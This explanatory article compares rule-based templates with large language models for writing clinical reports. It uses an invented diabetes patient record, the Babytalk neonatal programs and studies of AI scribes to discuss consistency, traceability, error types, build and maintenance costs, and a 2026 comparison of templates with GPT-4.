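# Templates and Language Models for Writing Clinical Reports: Consistency, Transparency and Errors

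## What a clinical report generator has to do

A clinical report generator is software that turns information about a patient into a document, such as a visit note, a discharge summary or a letter about blood results. Researchers call the wider field natural language generation. Its early programs relied on rules and prewritten text (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Natural Language Generation in Healthcare*). Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, many developers have turned to large language models (LLMs), which write by predicting which words are likely to come next. Some products combine LLMs with rules and prewritten text.

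Clinician-facing reports include the hospital discharge report, which is the main channel between inpatient and outpatient care and affects medication safety and readmissions through its quality, according to *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports*. Conventional discharge reports often arrive late or incomplete, according to the same paper, so the standard for a generator to match is fairly low. Patient-facing reports include result letters and plain-language summaries.

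The same data can be used to write reports for both clinicians and families. Reiter (2025), in the textbook *Natural Language Generation*, describes Babytalk, a family of rule-based programs that wrote about babies in neonatal intensive care from the hospital's electronic record. One program summarised recent events for doctors and nurses who had to decide on treatment. Another wrote a handover for the nurse starting a twelve-hour shift, including ventilator pressures and breath volumes. A third wrote a daily report for parents, telling them, for example, that their baby had been stable and had grown from 860 to 1,113 grams. The programs had similar designs but different rules for what to include, and the parents' version also had its own rules for wording.

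A clinical report generator takes input in three main forms. The first is a structured record, which holds patient data in named fields with defined values. Generating text from it is called "data-to-text". The second is existing text, such as earlier notes and referral letters, and generating from it is called "text-to-text". (Lyu and colleagues also count diagnosis codes and medication lists as text, so the boundary varies between papers. Some of the systems they review start from an X-ray or other image.) The third is recorded speech. An AI scribe, a product that drafts a note from a recorded consultation, first transcribes the recording and then has an LLM turn the transcript into a note. Each stage works only from the previous stage's output, as Kuhn (2026) explains in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, so a rash that the doctor sees but never mentions aloud cannot reach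 the note this way. The transcript can also be wrong. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which speech recognition turned an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day into at least ten minutes.

### An invented patient record

The record below is invented. It is small enough to check by eye, and it serves as the example from here on.

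| Field | Content | What it means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age | 58 | In years |
| HbA1c | 8.1%; 7.4% in May | The share of haemoglobin with glucose attached, a guide to average blood sugar over the past two to three months. Higher means more sugar. |
| eGFR | 52; 61 in May | Estimated glomerular filtration rate: roughly how much blood the kidneys filter, in millilitres per minute for a standard body size. Lower is worse. |
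| Potassium | Not measured | A blood salt that the kidneys keep within a narrow range. Too much or too little can disturb the heartbeat. |
| Metformin | 1 g twice daily | A tablet that lowers blood sugar. The kidneys clear it, so doctors review the dose as eGFR falls. |
| Allergies | Field empty | Nobody has entered an allergy, and nobody has entered "none known" either. |

The record contains no name, sex or diagnosis. Metformin and an HbA1c of 8.1% make type 2 diabetes very likely, but a program that writes "type 2 diabetes" has inferred the diagnosis. The empty allergy field is even harder to interpret, because it could mean that the patient has no allergies or that nobody asked.

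### The jobs in writing a report

Reiter divides the work into five stages, from finding patterns in raw data to producing grammatical sentences. The overview by van Miltenburg and Lin (2025) lists six classical steps. These start later, with choosing the content, and divide the wording more finely. For a clinical report, it is enough to separate four jobs: computing comparisons, choosing what to say, ordering it and wording it.

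A report generator first has to calculate figures that are not in the record. In the invented record, these include the rise in HbA1c of 0.7 percentage points, the fall in eGFR of 9, or about 15%, and the daily metformin dose of 2 g. Real data also need cleaning. Babytalk's heart-rate signal dropped to zero whenever a sensor lost contact with a baby's skin, and the software had to recognise that the heart had not stopped. Nurses often entered the time of a procedure from memory, so the software searched the sensor data for traces of the procedure and corrected the time. The generator then has to interpret the data, which requires medical knowledge. For example, an eGFR below 60 counts as chronic kidney disease only if it lasts for more than three months, so one reading of 52 cannot establish the diagnosis.

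A clinical report generator has to choose what to say and leave out most of the record. *Data-to-text summarisation of patient records*, from 2013, describes a patient whose record ran to 54 pages and 8,190 words. A program reduced it to about 300 words, in one version centred on procedures and another centred on clinical problems. The right version depends on what the reader wants to know.

A report can mislead by leaving things out, even when every sentence is true. An early version of Babytalk reported only sudden changes, because those matter most clinically. It produced a text in which a baby's skin oxygen reading suddenly decreased to 8.1 and then suddenly decreased to 9.3. It left out the slow rise to 19 between the two falls. Readers complained that the text made no sense, and Reiter's solution is to mention the slow rise too.

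Ordering is often simple in a rule-based system because a script fixes the order, but someone still has to choose that order. A letter to the family doctor about the invented patient might open with the kidney result, because it can affect the metformin dose, while a letter to the patient might open with the next appointment.

Wording covers choosing terms, combining facts into sentences, and grammar. A drop in blood oxygen can be a "desaturation" for a nurse and a "temporary drop in blood oxygen saturation" for a parent. Combining facts is riskier. In Reiter's example, a sentence says that the nurse gave the baby morphine and the baby vomited. Both facts are true, but many readers will infer that the morphine caused the vomiting. Similarly, "Kidney function has fallen on metformin 1 g twice daily" would suggest that metformin caused the invented patient's decline in kidney function.

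Either rules or an LLM can do any of these jobs, so the choice between them is a separate one for each job. Van Miltenburg and Lin contrast the step-by-step designs with "end-to-end" generation, in which one model goes straight from data to text. According to Reiter, such models still make the same decisions, but inside the network, where nobody can inspect them. He also judged that neural systems were better at expressing content than at selecting it, though the LLM outputs in his book date mostly from 2023.

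### Three things called a template

An *automatic template* is fixed text that software selects and fills from a structured record by explicit rules. Reiter's definition of template generation covers everything from a mail merge to a script with conditions and arithmetic, as long as it produces the text from the data in a single step. For the invented patient, a template might be "Your HbA1c is [value]%, up from [previous value]% in [month]", with a rule that uses "up from" only when the new value is higher.

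A *fill-in template* is fixed text that a clinician inserts into a note and then has to edit. The usual form is the dot phrase, a keyboard shortcut that begins with a full stop. *The Utility of Dot Phrases and SmartPhrases in Improving Physician Documentation* gives the example of ".EDinterpreter", which produces a sentence stating that an interpreter was present, with gaps for the language, the time and the interpreter's number. Many templates also contain default findings, which are in the note before anyone examines the patient.

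One document can combine the two kinds. *Utilization and efficacy of DotPhrases in the electronic medical record* describes note templates for trainee paediatricians in which software filled in the vital signs and the doctors wrote other parts as free text. *Reducing Preventive-to-E/M Code Conversion Using a Diagnosis-Triggered Documentation Template* describes a clinic where a rule selected text, as in an automatic template, while a clinician was still writing the note. If the visit's diagnoses included "annual physical examination", the rule inserted an extra block of text.

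A *note format* is a layout of headings and instructions given to an LLM. It guides the wording without fixing it. The best-known format is SOAP (subjective, objective, assessment, plan). Makers of AI scribes also call this a template, as does *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), which checked 565 notes produced by three commercial scribes in June and August 2026. The products' version numbers and underlying models are unknown. One product wrote up each consultation in two formats, and the error counts were almost equal, at 0.447 and 0.461 confirmed findings per note. This result covers only one product and one pair of formats, but it fits the idea that a format affects layout more than accuracy.

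Sometimes a single template is two of these things at once. The emergency departments in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* introduced one note template for everyone. For doctors with an AI scribe, the software drafted the text under the template's main headings, while other doctors typed it themselves under the same headings. Readers therefore learn little from the term "template-based" in a product description unless they also know who or what writes the text.

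### How a language model produces text

An LLM is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose settings come from training on examples. O´Kane and colleagues define it by its training task, which is to predict the next word from the words before it. To write a report, the software splits the input and instructions into small units of text, converts them to numbers and calculates how likely each possible next unit is. It adds one unit and repeats the calculation on the longer text until it reaches a stopping point. After "HbA1c has", for example, a model might give "risen" a probability of 60%, "increased" 35% and "fallen" 1% (the figures are invented). If the software draws at random in those proportions, two runs on the same input can begin with different words and then mention different things. The probabilities depend on the patient data in the input, so a good model will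 nearly always write 8.1 where the record has 8.1. But an LLM generates the number from these probabilities, whereas an automatic template copies it from the field, so an LLM can write a wrong number in a sentence as fluent as a correct one.

### Consistency, transparency and errors

Run-to-run consistency is the degree to which a system gives the same report, or one with the same meaning, when it gets the same input again. Two reports can differ in wording but not in meaning, as with "HbA1c has risen to 8.1%" and "HbA1c has increased to 8.1%". If only one of them mentions the missing potassium test, they differ in meaning too. Rule-based systems, like LLMs, can produce varying reports, because developers sometimes vary the wording on purpose so that people who get regular reports do not read the same sentences each time.

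Transparency here means traceability, the ability to show which data and which rule or model step produced a given statement. An LLM's report may meet only part of this requirement, linking a sentence to the right laboratory result without giving a readable account of why the sentence is there. Reiter rates rule-based systems as transparent and neural ones as black boxes. He co-founded a company that built rule-based systems, but his claim that they are transparent is easy to accept because a developer can read the rules.

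An error is a departure from the source record. A report that copies a wrong laboratory value contains no error in this sense, even if the wrong value harms the patient. A consistent and transparent generator can still make errors. For example, a template might print "No known allergies" whenever the allergy field is empty. It prints the same words every time, and anyone can trace them to one line of code, but an empty field does not support the statement.

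That sentence is a *fabrication*, a statement the source does not support. So is "this 58-year-old woman", since the invented record does not give the patient's sex. Fox and colleagues confirmed 93 findings of invented identity. In one, the patient's name was inaudible and appeared in the note as "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand. The scribes had no access to patient records, and a scribe with access to the hospital's data would not need to guess a name. In another consultation, a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer about allergies, and the note listed a definite aspirin allergy, although aspirin can be an urgent treatment for chest pain.

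An *omission* is a clinically relevant fact in the source that is missing from the report. The fact may be that something was not done, like the potassium test. One of the scribes' notes listed a new prescription but gave no allergy status, even though the doctor had asked about allergies and the patient had answered.

A *wrong value* misstates something that is in the source. For example, one scribe changed an HbA1c of about 7.7% to 7.0%. Some papers classify this as hallucination, the common name for fabrication. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* does this for a summary that described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" when the source said "moderate". The review instructions in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) define fabrication separately, as content that is not in the transcript at all. The distinction is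 useful because a reviewer can look for wrong values by comparing the report with the source item by item.

*Wrong emphasis* is the hardest of the four to count, because every statement in the report may be true. A report on the invented patient could spend a paragraph on blood sugar and leave the fall in eGFR to its last line. Kuhn lists undue weight on secondary concerns among the known faults of AI scribes. Between August and October 2025, doctors at Stanford tried discharge summaries from a system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and gave safety feedback on 100 of them. They noted omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. Some of these omissions were cases of wrong emphasis, since the doctors' comments on them included details that the summary mentioned but didn't make prominent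 enough.

Such mismatches are common. Fox and colleagues sort errors into omission, addition, wrong output and misplaced text, but have no category for errors of emphasis. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* judges discharge instructions against a reference text, so a true statement about the patient can count as a hallucination if the reference neither contains nor implies it.

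The definitions are even harder to apply to reports for patients. "HbA1c shows your average blood sugar" is nowhere in the invented record, but a patient may need the sentence to understand the result, and *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* argues against counting such explanations as errors. Plain language can also oversimplify, and the study protocol *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)* includes unsafe oversimplification among its error categories. For example, "Your kidneys are working a little less well" adds no unsupported facts and changes no number, but it could leave the invented patient unaware that the metformin dose needs a review.

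## How a template system and a language model each write a report

Suppose a clinic wants software that writes a short letter to the family doctor after each diabetes blood test. The letter about the invented patient must report the fall in eGFR, because the metformin dose may need to change. It must also mention that the potassium result and allergy entry are missing. A developer could build the software with an automatic template or an LLM.

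### Writing the rules

The developer of an automatic template first has to find out what the letters should contain. Reiter (2022), in *What are the Problems with Rule-Based NLG?*, recommends starting from existing human-written texts, then asking experts to correct the rules and fill the gaps, then showing a prototype to the intended readers. Most of his projects had no good collection of texts, and the developers often worked from fewer than ten examples that clients or colleagues wrote on request. Human writers also include things that are not in the data. For example, a doctor might write that the patient looked well, which no rule can get from the invented record. Experts know the rare cases that the examples lack, but they can be wrong about what readers want.

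The next step is to set thresholds, because a rule can print "has risen" only if somebody has decided how big a rise counts. HbA1c results vary slightly from test to test even when the patient's condition hasn't changed, so reporting a rise from 7.4% to 7.5% would mislead. The rules below use thresholds of 0.5 percentage points for HbA1c and 5 for eGFR. Both numbers are invented, and in a real clinic the doctors would have to choose them.

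The doctors then approve a set of sentences, and the developer attaches a condition to each. Square brackets mark the places where the software copies a value from the record.

```
1  eGFR
   IF no result                        -> "No eGFR result."
   ELSE IF fall since last test >= 5   -> "eGFR has fallen to [new] from [old] in [month]."
   ELSE                                -> "eGFR is [new]."

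2  Dose check
   IF rule 1 found a fall
   AND metformin is on the list        -> "Please review the metformin dose."

3  HbA1c
   IF no result                        -> "No HbA1c result."
   ELSE IF rise since last test >= 0.5 -> "HbA1c has risen to [new]% from [old]% in [month]."
   ELSE                                -> "HbA1c is [new]%."

4  Potassium
   IF no result                        -> "No potassium result."
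   ELSE IF outside laboratory's range  -> "Potassium is [value], outside the normal range."
   ELSE                                -> "Potassium is [value]."

5  Allergies
   IF field is empty                   -> "Allergy status not recorded."
   ELSE IF field = "none known"        -> "No known allergies."
   ELSE                                -> "Allergies: [list]."
```

Two more rules cover age and metformin. The age rule prints the age, or a note that it is missing, or a request to check an impossible entry such as 580. The metformin rule prints the dose, or that metformin is not on the medication list, or that the record has no medication list. For the invented patient the software produces this:

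> Patient aged 58. eGFR has fallen to 52 from 61 in May. The medication list includes metformin 1 g twice daily. Please review the metformin dose. HbA1c has risen to 8.1% from 7.4% in May. No potassium result. Allergy status not recorded.

The allergy rule has three branches so that an empty field never prints "No known allergies". This works only if staff enter "none known" for patients who have no allergies. If a nurse hears "no allergies" and leaves the field blank, that blank is identical to one left because nobody asked, and the template has to print "not recorded" for both.

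The letter is accurate but choppy. The developer could join two of the results: "Since May, eGFR has fallen to 52 and HbA1c has risen to 8.1%." That needs another rule, because the sentence is true only when both earlier results date from May. The joined sentence may also lead the reader to connect the two changes. Babytalk's developers joined sentences very cautiously for this reason, and most of the commercial systems that Reiter knows of make only simple joins. Short sentences are also easier for weaker readers.

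### Testing the rules, and why they multiply

The letter contains six statements (age, eGFR, metformin, HbA1c, potassium and allergies), each with three states, so there are 3⁶ = 729 possible letters, ignoring the values that fill the brackets. The request for a dose review adds none, because the eGFR and metformin statements determine whether it appears. A computer can print all 729, and a doctor could read them in about 12 hours at a minute each. In practice there is much less to check, because the letters contain only 19 different sentences.

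Developers also keep a library of test cases, which pair inputs with the expected text, and rerun it after every change. Unusual patients make the most useful cases. For example, a patient on metformin may have had an eGFR of 28 since May. The system prints "eGFR is 28" but doesn't request a dose review because the eGFR hasn't fallen, even though doctors normally stop metformin when eGFR is below 30. The obvious fix is to also request a review whenever eGFR is below 45. For patients on metformin, this splits one of the eGFR states in two, which increases the number of possible letters from 729 to 810.

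Arithmetic can also cause errors. Suppose the doctors had set the HbA1c threshold at 0.7, which is exactly the invented patient's rise. Most programming languages store decimals in binary and calculate 8.1 − 7.4 as 0.6999999999999993, just below the threshold. The letter would then leave out the rise unless the program rounded the result first.

The rules still do not cover a *fall* in HbA1c, which is good news the family doctor may want. Adding a fourth state for HbA1c brings the total to 1,080. A letter with twenty statements of three states each would have about 3.5 billion versions, and testers could read only a sample. Deliberate variation in wording adds more, and Reiter has seen one paragraph with more than a million possible versions. According to his 2022 account, the individual sentences are often easy to write, but it is hard to make them read well together in whatever combination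 the data produce.

The preprint of Reiter's textbook accidentally shows how errors can enter a template as its rules multiply. It starts with a three-branch template for basketball results and expands it to seven branches so that the verb can depend on the margin. Two of the new conditions compare a team's score with itself, so the template describes a ten-point win by the second team as a narrow one. Another condition uses "greater than or equal to" instead of "greater than", so the template reports a draw as a narrow win for the first team. A careful reader can find these errors in the code, and a few test cases would expose them. For larger projects, Reiter advises splitting the program into modules, each with its own job, because they are easier to reuse and repair than one long list of conditions.

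### BT-45 and BT-Nurse

Babytalk, the family of programs for neonatal intensive care, used this kind of series of modules, so it was more elaborate than an automatic template. It still wrote entirely by rules, and it is the best-documented attempt at rule-based writing on a hospital ward.

BT-45 summarised about 45 minutes of monitor signals and events such as drug doses. The 2009 paper *Automatic generation of textual summaries from neonatal intensive care data* describes an off-ward experiment that compared BT-45's summaries with graphs and human experts' summaries of the same kind of data. The experts' summaries led to better decisions than graphs did, while BT-45's led to decisions about as good as those made from graphs. Prose could evidently beat graphs, so the problem lay in BT-45's texts, which handled time less well than the experts' texts and lacked a good narrative.

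In *BT-Nurse*, Hunter, Freer and colleagues describe a program of the same name that covered a whole twelve-hour shift. It took all its data from the ward's existing record system, including monitor signals sampled every second, so nurses had no extra data to enter. It extracted a little information from free text by searching for keywords. If nobody had entered the time of an intubation (the insertion of a breathing tube), it estimated the time from the hourly ventilator readings. It then removed false signals, picked out events such as a slow heartbeat, and applied medical rules from a consultant and a senior nurse to assess which events mattered and what had caused them. Some parts of the summary had a fixed layout. To describe the events of the shift, the program chose a few important ones and built a paragraph around each. The summary covered only breathing and circulation, two of the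 ten body systems in a full summary.

For two months, nurses at the Royal Infirmary of Edinburgh tried BT-Nurse for babies in their care. Of the 93 nurses on the staff, 54 took part. They gave 165 ratings of 148 summaries, which covered 31 babies.

| The summary was... | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Understandable | 90.3% | 7.9% | 1.8% |
| Accurate | 70.3% | 24.2% | 5.5% |
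| Helpful | 58.8% | 33.3% | 7.9% |

These are percentages of ratings, and some nurses gave more than one. Nurses who had just finished a shift with the baby were in the best position to judge accuracy, and 65.8% of their ratings agreed that the summary was accurate, compared with 73.9% for nurses coming on duty. The difference was not statistically significant. The figures may overstate the program's quality because, as Reiter mentions in his textbook, the ethics approval required a research nurse to screen each summary before the duty nurse saw it. They also can't be compared with scores for human-written reports, since nurses on this ward did not write detailed handover reports.

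The nurses' written comments are more informative than the ratings. Hunter and colleagues divided them into 237 points, 109 of which asked for missing content. Many of these were about subjects the program did not try to cover, such as nutrition, but even without those, nurses asked for more content much more often than for less. One nurse pointed out that a very small baby had a size 2.0 breathing tube. BT-Nurse never reported tube size because it seldom matters, and it had no rule for including the size when it was important, as it was for this baby.

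Another 46 points concerned incorrect content. Some errors were already in the patient record, but most came from bugs. For example, the program misread a database table and listed problems as current after staff had resolved them. Only 11 points were about language. Eight were about problems with the narrative, such as missing links between an observation and the treatment that followed, or the lack of a clear overall picture.

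Sambaraju, Reiter and colleagues (2011), in *What is in a text and what does it do*, looked for the source of the narrative problem by comparing BT-Nurse's output with 32 summaries that an expert nurse had written for the project. The program gave more times and trends than the nurse, but it could not represent an interval with a start and an end, so it could not report that one thing happened *while* another was going on. The nurse did report this, for example when describing how a baby's need for oxygen rose during a spell of breathing support. They also closely examined one pair of texts, one by the nurse and one by an earlier version of the program. The nurse began with the baby and how he was breathing, while BT-Nurse began with a drop in oxygen saturation and did not mention the baby until the seventh line.

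Even after screening, 70% agreement on accuracy is too low for a handover document. Hunter and colleagues called the program a proof of concept and wrote that its accuracy had to improve. A rule-based program can still produce false statements if its code has bugs. But once a developer corrects how the program reads the misread table, that error is fixed in every later summary.

The cancer program in *Data-to-text summarisation of patient records* did better, but its task was easier. Twenty-one doctors and final-year medical students answered ten questions about each of two patients, using the hospital documents for one and the program's summaries for the other. They answered 80% of the questions correctly with the summaries and 75% with the documents, which is not a significant difference, but they took about half as long with the summaries. The program's sentence patterns had slots for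 types of event, as in "Patient had [procedure] which revealed [clinical problem]". An unfamiliar operation therefore needed no new rule if it was classified as a procedure, but people had to write rules by hand for any new type of event.

### Building the same letter with an LLM

An LLM can write the letter without anyone composing its sentences in advance. The developer still has to write a program that collects the patient's data and turns them into text for the model, and this program needs rules of its own.

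The allergy field shows why. If the program skips empty fields, the model receives nothing about allergies and will probably leave them out of the letter. If the program sends "Allergies:" with no value, the model may fill the gap with "No known allergies", one of the most common phrases in medical notes. Sending "Allergies: not recorded" is safer, but someone has to write the first branch of rule 5 again to do it.

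Units matter for the same reason. When Reiter gave ChatGPT weather data in 2023, the wind speeds in his published prompt had no unit. The forecast gave them in kilometres per hour, but they were in miles per hour. HbA1c also has two common units, and 8.1% is the same as 65 millimoles per mole, so a model given only "8.1" or "65" has to infer the unit. Reiter also reported in *building NLG systems* in June 2024 that his student Barkavi Sundararajan had found that LLMs describe data better when the input is well structured.

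The program can also do the arithmetic. In June 2023, Reiter wrote in *LLMs and Data-to-text* that everyone he had recently asked preferred to calculate the important findings separately and give them to the LLM. For the invented patient, the input would then include "eGFR change since May: −9".

The developer next writes the prompt, the instructions that go to the model with the data. It might read:

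> Write a letter to the patient's family doctor in at most 100 words. Use only facts from the record below. Begin with any result that could affect treatment. Mention any item that is "not recorded". Do not name a diagnosis unless the record contains it. Use the headings Results, Medication and Missing information.

The last sentence specifies the note format. All these instructions only change the probabilities of the words that follow, so the model can fail to follow them. They can also conflict. The record contains no request to review the metformin dose, so a model that strictly follows "only facts from the record" may omit the request. If the developer adds "suggest any action that is needed", the model may also suggest a kidney scan in the next letter.

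*Promptware Engineering* (2025) describes prompt writing as largely trial and error. Reiter (2026), in *Software engineering of prompts*, describes a cycle in which developers find a failure and add a rule to the prompt, which sometimes causes new errors. Trivial changes of wording can change the output a great deal. Developers can also put a few example letters in the prompt, which often convey the desired length and style better than a description would. However, if an example letter includes a potassium of 4.2, that number can appear in another patient's letter.

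### Sampling settings and output structure

The developer may also be able to control how the software picks each word, usually by setting the *temperature*, T. The software raises each word's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. In the previous section's invented example, "HbA1c has" continues with "risen" at 60%, "increased" at 35% and "fallen" at 1%. A temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 the software squares them, which after rescaling gives about 75%, 25% and 0.02%. At 0 it always picks the most likely word. Another common setting, *top-p*, discards unlikely words. With top-p at 0.9, the software keeps the smallest group of words whose probabilities add up to at least 90%, so here it can choose only "risen" or "increased".

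A low temperature makes an error like "fallen" less likely, provided that the right word was already the most probable. If the model gives the highest probability to "No known allergies" for a patient who has an allergy, a temperature of 0 makes that error more consistent. Even at 0, the output can change if the vendor updates the model.

Finally, the developer can require a fixed output structure, usually a set of named fields that other software can read. One way to enforce it is to set the probability of any continuation that would break the structure to zero at each step. The allergy field, for instance, might accept only "listed", "none known" or "not recorded". The model could then return this for the invented patient:

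```
{
  "egfr": 52,
  "hba1c_percent": 8.1,
  "potassium": null,
  "allergy_status": "none known"
}
```

Every field has the right name and a permitted value, so the software accepts the output, but the last line is false. The software checks the output only against the list of permitted values, not against the patient's record. A badly designed structure can even cause errors. If it has a compulsory field for sex that accepts only "male" or "female", the model must return one even though the record gives neither. If it has no field for missing tests, the output may not mention the missing potassium test. The developer can prevent both errors by allowing "not recorded" in every field.

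### Adding speech recognition

An AI scribe uses a speech-recognition model to transcribe the conversation before the LLM writes the report. This model picks the words that best fit the sound, and when two phrases sound alike, it can also consider how likely each one is. Reiter's example is "strawberry ice cream", which sounds much like "strawberry I scream". The method helps with everyday phrases, but it can replace a rare drug name with a more common word that sounds similar. Many products also have to identify who is speaking. If a doctor says "My father had a heart attack at fifty" and the software attributes the remark to the patient, the record could give the patient the wrong family history.

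The LLM then writes the report from the transcript, using a prompt and a note format. If the transcript has "fifteen" where the doctor said "fifty", a reviewer who has only the transcript cannot catch the mistake.

Reiter describes an early scribe, Note Generator, which the British company Babylon put into use in 2022. Its developers took BART, a language model from around 2020 that had been trained to summarise using almost 300,000 news articles, and trained it further on 10,000 consultations and the doctors' own summaries of them. Doctors wanted to see the note as it was being written during the consultation, so the program added text but never changed what was already on the screen. If a patient gave a dose and corrected it five minutes later, the program could add the correction, but the doctor had to delete the earlier line. Twenty doctors spent 9% less time editing its notes than they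 had spent writing notes by hand, and the edited notes seemed to have slightly fewer mistakes. The comparison was between different consultations before and after the program arrived, and it is weak evidence about current scribes, which can use far stronger models.

The table shows how a fabrication or an omission can enter the report at each step. The examples use the invented patient unless they mention another.

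| Step | Fabrication | Omission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Template: handling empty fields | An empty allergy field produces "No known allergies" | A missing potassium result produces no sentence |
| Template: thresholds | One eGFR below 60 produces "chronic kidney disease" | Another patient's steady eGFR of 28 produces no request for a dose review |
| LLM: assembling the input | The program attaches a result from another patient | The program skips empty fields |
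| LLM: prompt and note format | A "Diagnosis" heading leads the model to supply one | The 100-word limit squeezes out the missing test |
| LLM: choosing words | "This 58-year-old woman" | The letter ends without the allergy line |
| LLM: output structure | A compulsory field for sex forces a guess | There is no field for missing tests |
| AI scribe: speech recognition | An unclear word becomes a drug that nobody mentioned | A quiet answer about allergies never reaches the transcript |

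Template errors recur whenever a record meets the same condition, which makes them easier to reproduce and repair. The same is true of errors in the program that assembles the LLM's input, because that program is ordinary code. Errors in the LLM's wording are harder to trace because they may appear for one patient but not for another with almost identical data.

### What each costs to build, change and maintain

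Babytalk took around 6 person-years to develop, for one hospital. Reiter and his colleagues discussed turning it into a commercial product, and estimated that a version many hospitals could install would take about 50 person-years to build and perhaps a team of ten to maintain. At the time, only five to ten British hospitals had sensors and record systems good enough to use it. Potential partners also worried about lawsuits if a bug led to bad advice. The product never went ahead. The diabetes letter would take a tiny fraction of that work, because it has seven rules and no sensor signals to interpret.

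A first version is much cheaper to build with an LLM than with templates. In 2026, Reiter called it revolutionary that people who know no programming language can now build a working system by writing a prompt. But each report costs more to generate. In June 2023, he estimated that a GPT-4 response cost at least $0.10 and took 5 to 10 seconds, whereas a template produces a report almost instantly and for almost nothing. Those prices are now out of date. In a hospital, checking the output is likely to cost more than generating it, because nobody can list all the letters an LLM might write.

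Both systems are awkward to change. To add blood pressure to the template, the developer writes a rule, the doctors approve its sentences, and the tests run again. In a large system, one new rule can unexpectedly break another, as Reiter warned in 2022. With an LLM, the same change may take one more data field and a line in the prompt. But that line can affect any sentence in any letter, including letters about patients with no blood pressure reading, so the developer must repeat all the tests.

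Successful software usually costs more to maintain than to develop. *Maintaining NLG Systems* (Reiter, 2024) describes how the Edinburgh hospital wanted to keep BT-Family, the version of Babytalk for parents, after the research project finished. The hospital's record system, treatments and guidelines kept changing, the academics could not keep up, and after a few years the hospital stopped using the program on the ward. An LLM system faces all these changes too, and its model can also change or disappear. When a vendor retires a model, the developer has to rework the prompt for the replacement. A hospital can avoid forced model changes by running a downloaded model on its own computers, but it then has to manage those computers, and the model will eventually fall behind newer ones.

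Nobody seems to know which approach is cheaper over ten years. In October 2024, Reiter had never seen an academic paper on maintaining any kind of text-generation system, and his textbook, which he finished that June, does not settle the question. In May 2026, he still doubted that anyone understood how to maintain a prompt-based system as models change.

Some parts of Reiter's case for rules have aged better than others. In 2023 he argued that LLMs wrote good sentences but were poor at analysing data and organising long texts. ChatGPT, for example, had ended a weather summary by saying that the day appeared to be sunny, when the data contained nothing about sun or cloud. In August 2024 he reported in *The latest/trendiest tech isnt always appropriate* that some companies had tried LLMs for writing reports from data and gone back to older methods, though he allowed that better models might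 solve the problem. Better models have since solved much of it. The models of December 2026 can handle far harder analysis than the subtraction in the invented record, and they can write long, well-organised documents, so ChatGPT's failures in 2023 are not a good reason to reject an LLM today.

The argument from control is stronger because it does not depend on how capable the model is. Suppose a clinic must show in advance that no letter will ever print "No known allergies" for an empty field. It can show this for rule 5 by reading three lines, but not for a prompt, however rarely the model fails. Reiter (2025), in *Key messages from my NLG book*, therefore keeps rules for core content that has to be correct and allows LLMs to improve the text or add less critical information.

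That advice suits a letter with a few predictable statements drawn from a structured record. It helps little with a recorded consultation or old notes, where patients and doctors can say almost anything. Reiter himself notes that developers rarely use rules to turn one text into another, so the practical alternative to an LLM for an AI scribe's work is usually a person typing the notes.

Writing rules probably takes less work now, too. The Babytalk estimates predate AI coding assistants, which Reiter agreed in 2026 can make programmers much more productive. An LLM could draft the seven rules for the diabetes letter in minutes, and the clinic's doctors could still read every line before the software sent anything.

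## Comparing the two on the same patient data

In a fair comparison of rules and an LLM, both systems get the same patient data, and the same people judge the reports by the same criteria. Scores from separate studies cannot show which writes better clinical reports. For example, the Edinburgh nurses' ratings of BT-Nurse cannot be compared with Fox and colleagues' error counts for an AI scribe, because the patients, data, reviewers and definition of an error were all different.

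Even when both systems get the same input, the result depends on how much processing was done beforehand in code. For the invented patient, both could start from the raw record, with its eGFR values of 52 and 61. The LLM would then have to do the subtraction that the template software does in code. If both instead started from finished facts, such as "eGFR has fallen by 9" and "metformin dose needs review", the comparison would test little more than ordering and wording. An LLM that writes well but makes mistakes with numbers could do worse than the template software on the raw record and better on the finished facts.

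The comparison can also be unfair if one system took much more work to develop, as when a template draws on months of interviews with experts and the prompt was written in an afternoon. Reviewers should not know which system wrote which report, although they may soon recognise a template's repeated sentences. Both systems also have to be given a structured record, so readers can learn very little from these comparisons about AI scribes, which write notes from conversations.

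### Templates and GPT-4 in speech therapy

Zhou, Ringeval and Portet published the most direct comparison in May 2026, in *Automated Clinical Report Generation for Remote Cognitive Remediation*. Cognitive remediation is training for mental skills such as memory and attention. Patients did exercises at home with a virtual assistant, and the reports summarised these sessions for speech therapists. One system used templates built from expert knowledge, and the other was GPT-4 used "zero-shot", meaning its prompt contained instructions but no example reports. Both systems used the same structured variables, according to PulseAugur's *LLMs and templates offer trade-offs for AI clinical report generation*, an AI-generated summary of the paper.

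Eight evaluators, who were speech therapists and final-year students, scored the reports on nine criteria. The templates scored higher on fluidity, coherence and presentation of results, while GPT-4 scored higher on conciseness. None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of criteria.

The templates' higher scores for fluidity are surprising, since even Reiter thought in 2023 that LLMs wrote good sentences. The templates also scored higher on coherence. Fluidity and coherence are both part of linguistic quality, so these results fit poorly with PulseAugur's description of a trade-off between the templates' reliability and GPT-4's linguistic quality. GPT-4's advantage was concision, which is only a merit if the shorter report still contains everything the therapist needs. The templates are more traceable by design, whatever the evaluators thought.

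GPT-4's reports are probably older than the paper. The announcement of Zhou's doctoral defence in November 2024, LIG's *Affect-aware Natural Language Generation* (2024), already mentions the template system, the GPT-4 experiments and a human evaluation. The model tested is therefore probably at least two years older than those a clinic could choose in December 2026. According to the same announcement, experts were hard to get and there were no example texts to learn from, which would explain the small number of evaluators and the zero-shot prompt.

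### Why eight evaluators may be too few

A non-significant result might mean that two systems are about equally good, or that the study was too small to find a difference. With eight evaluators and nine criteria, it may have been impossible for any difference to be significant.

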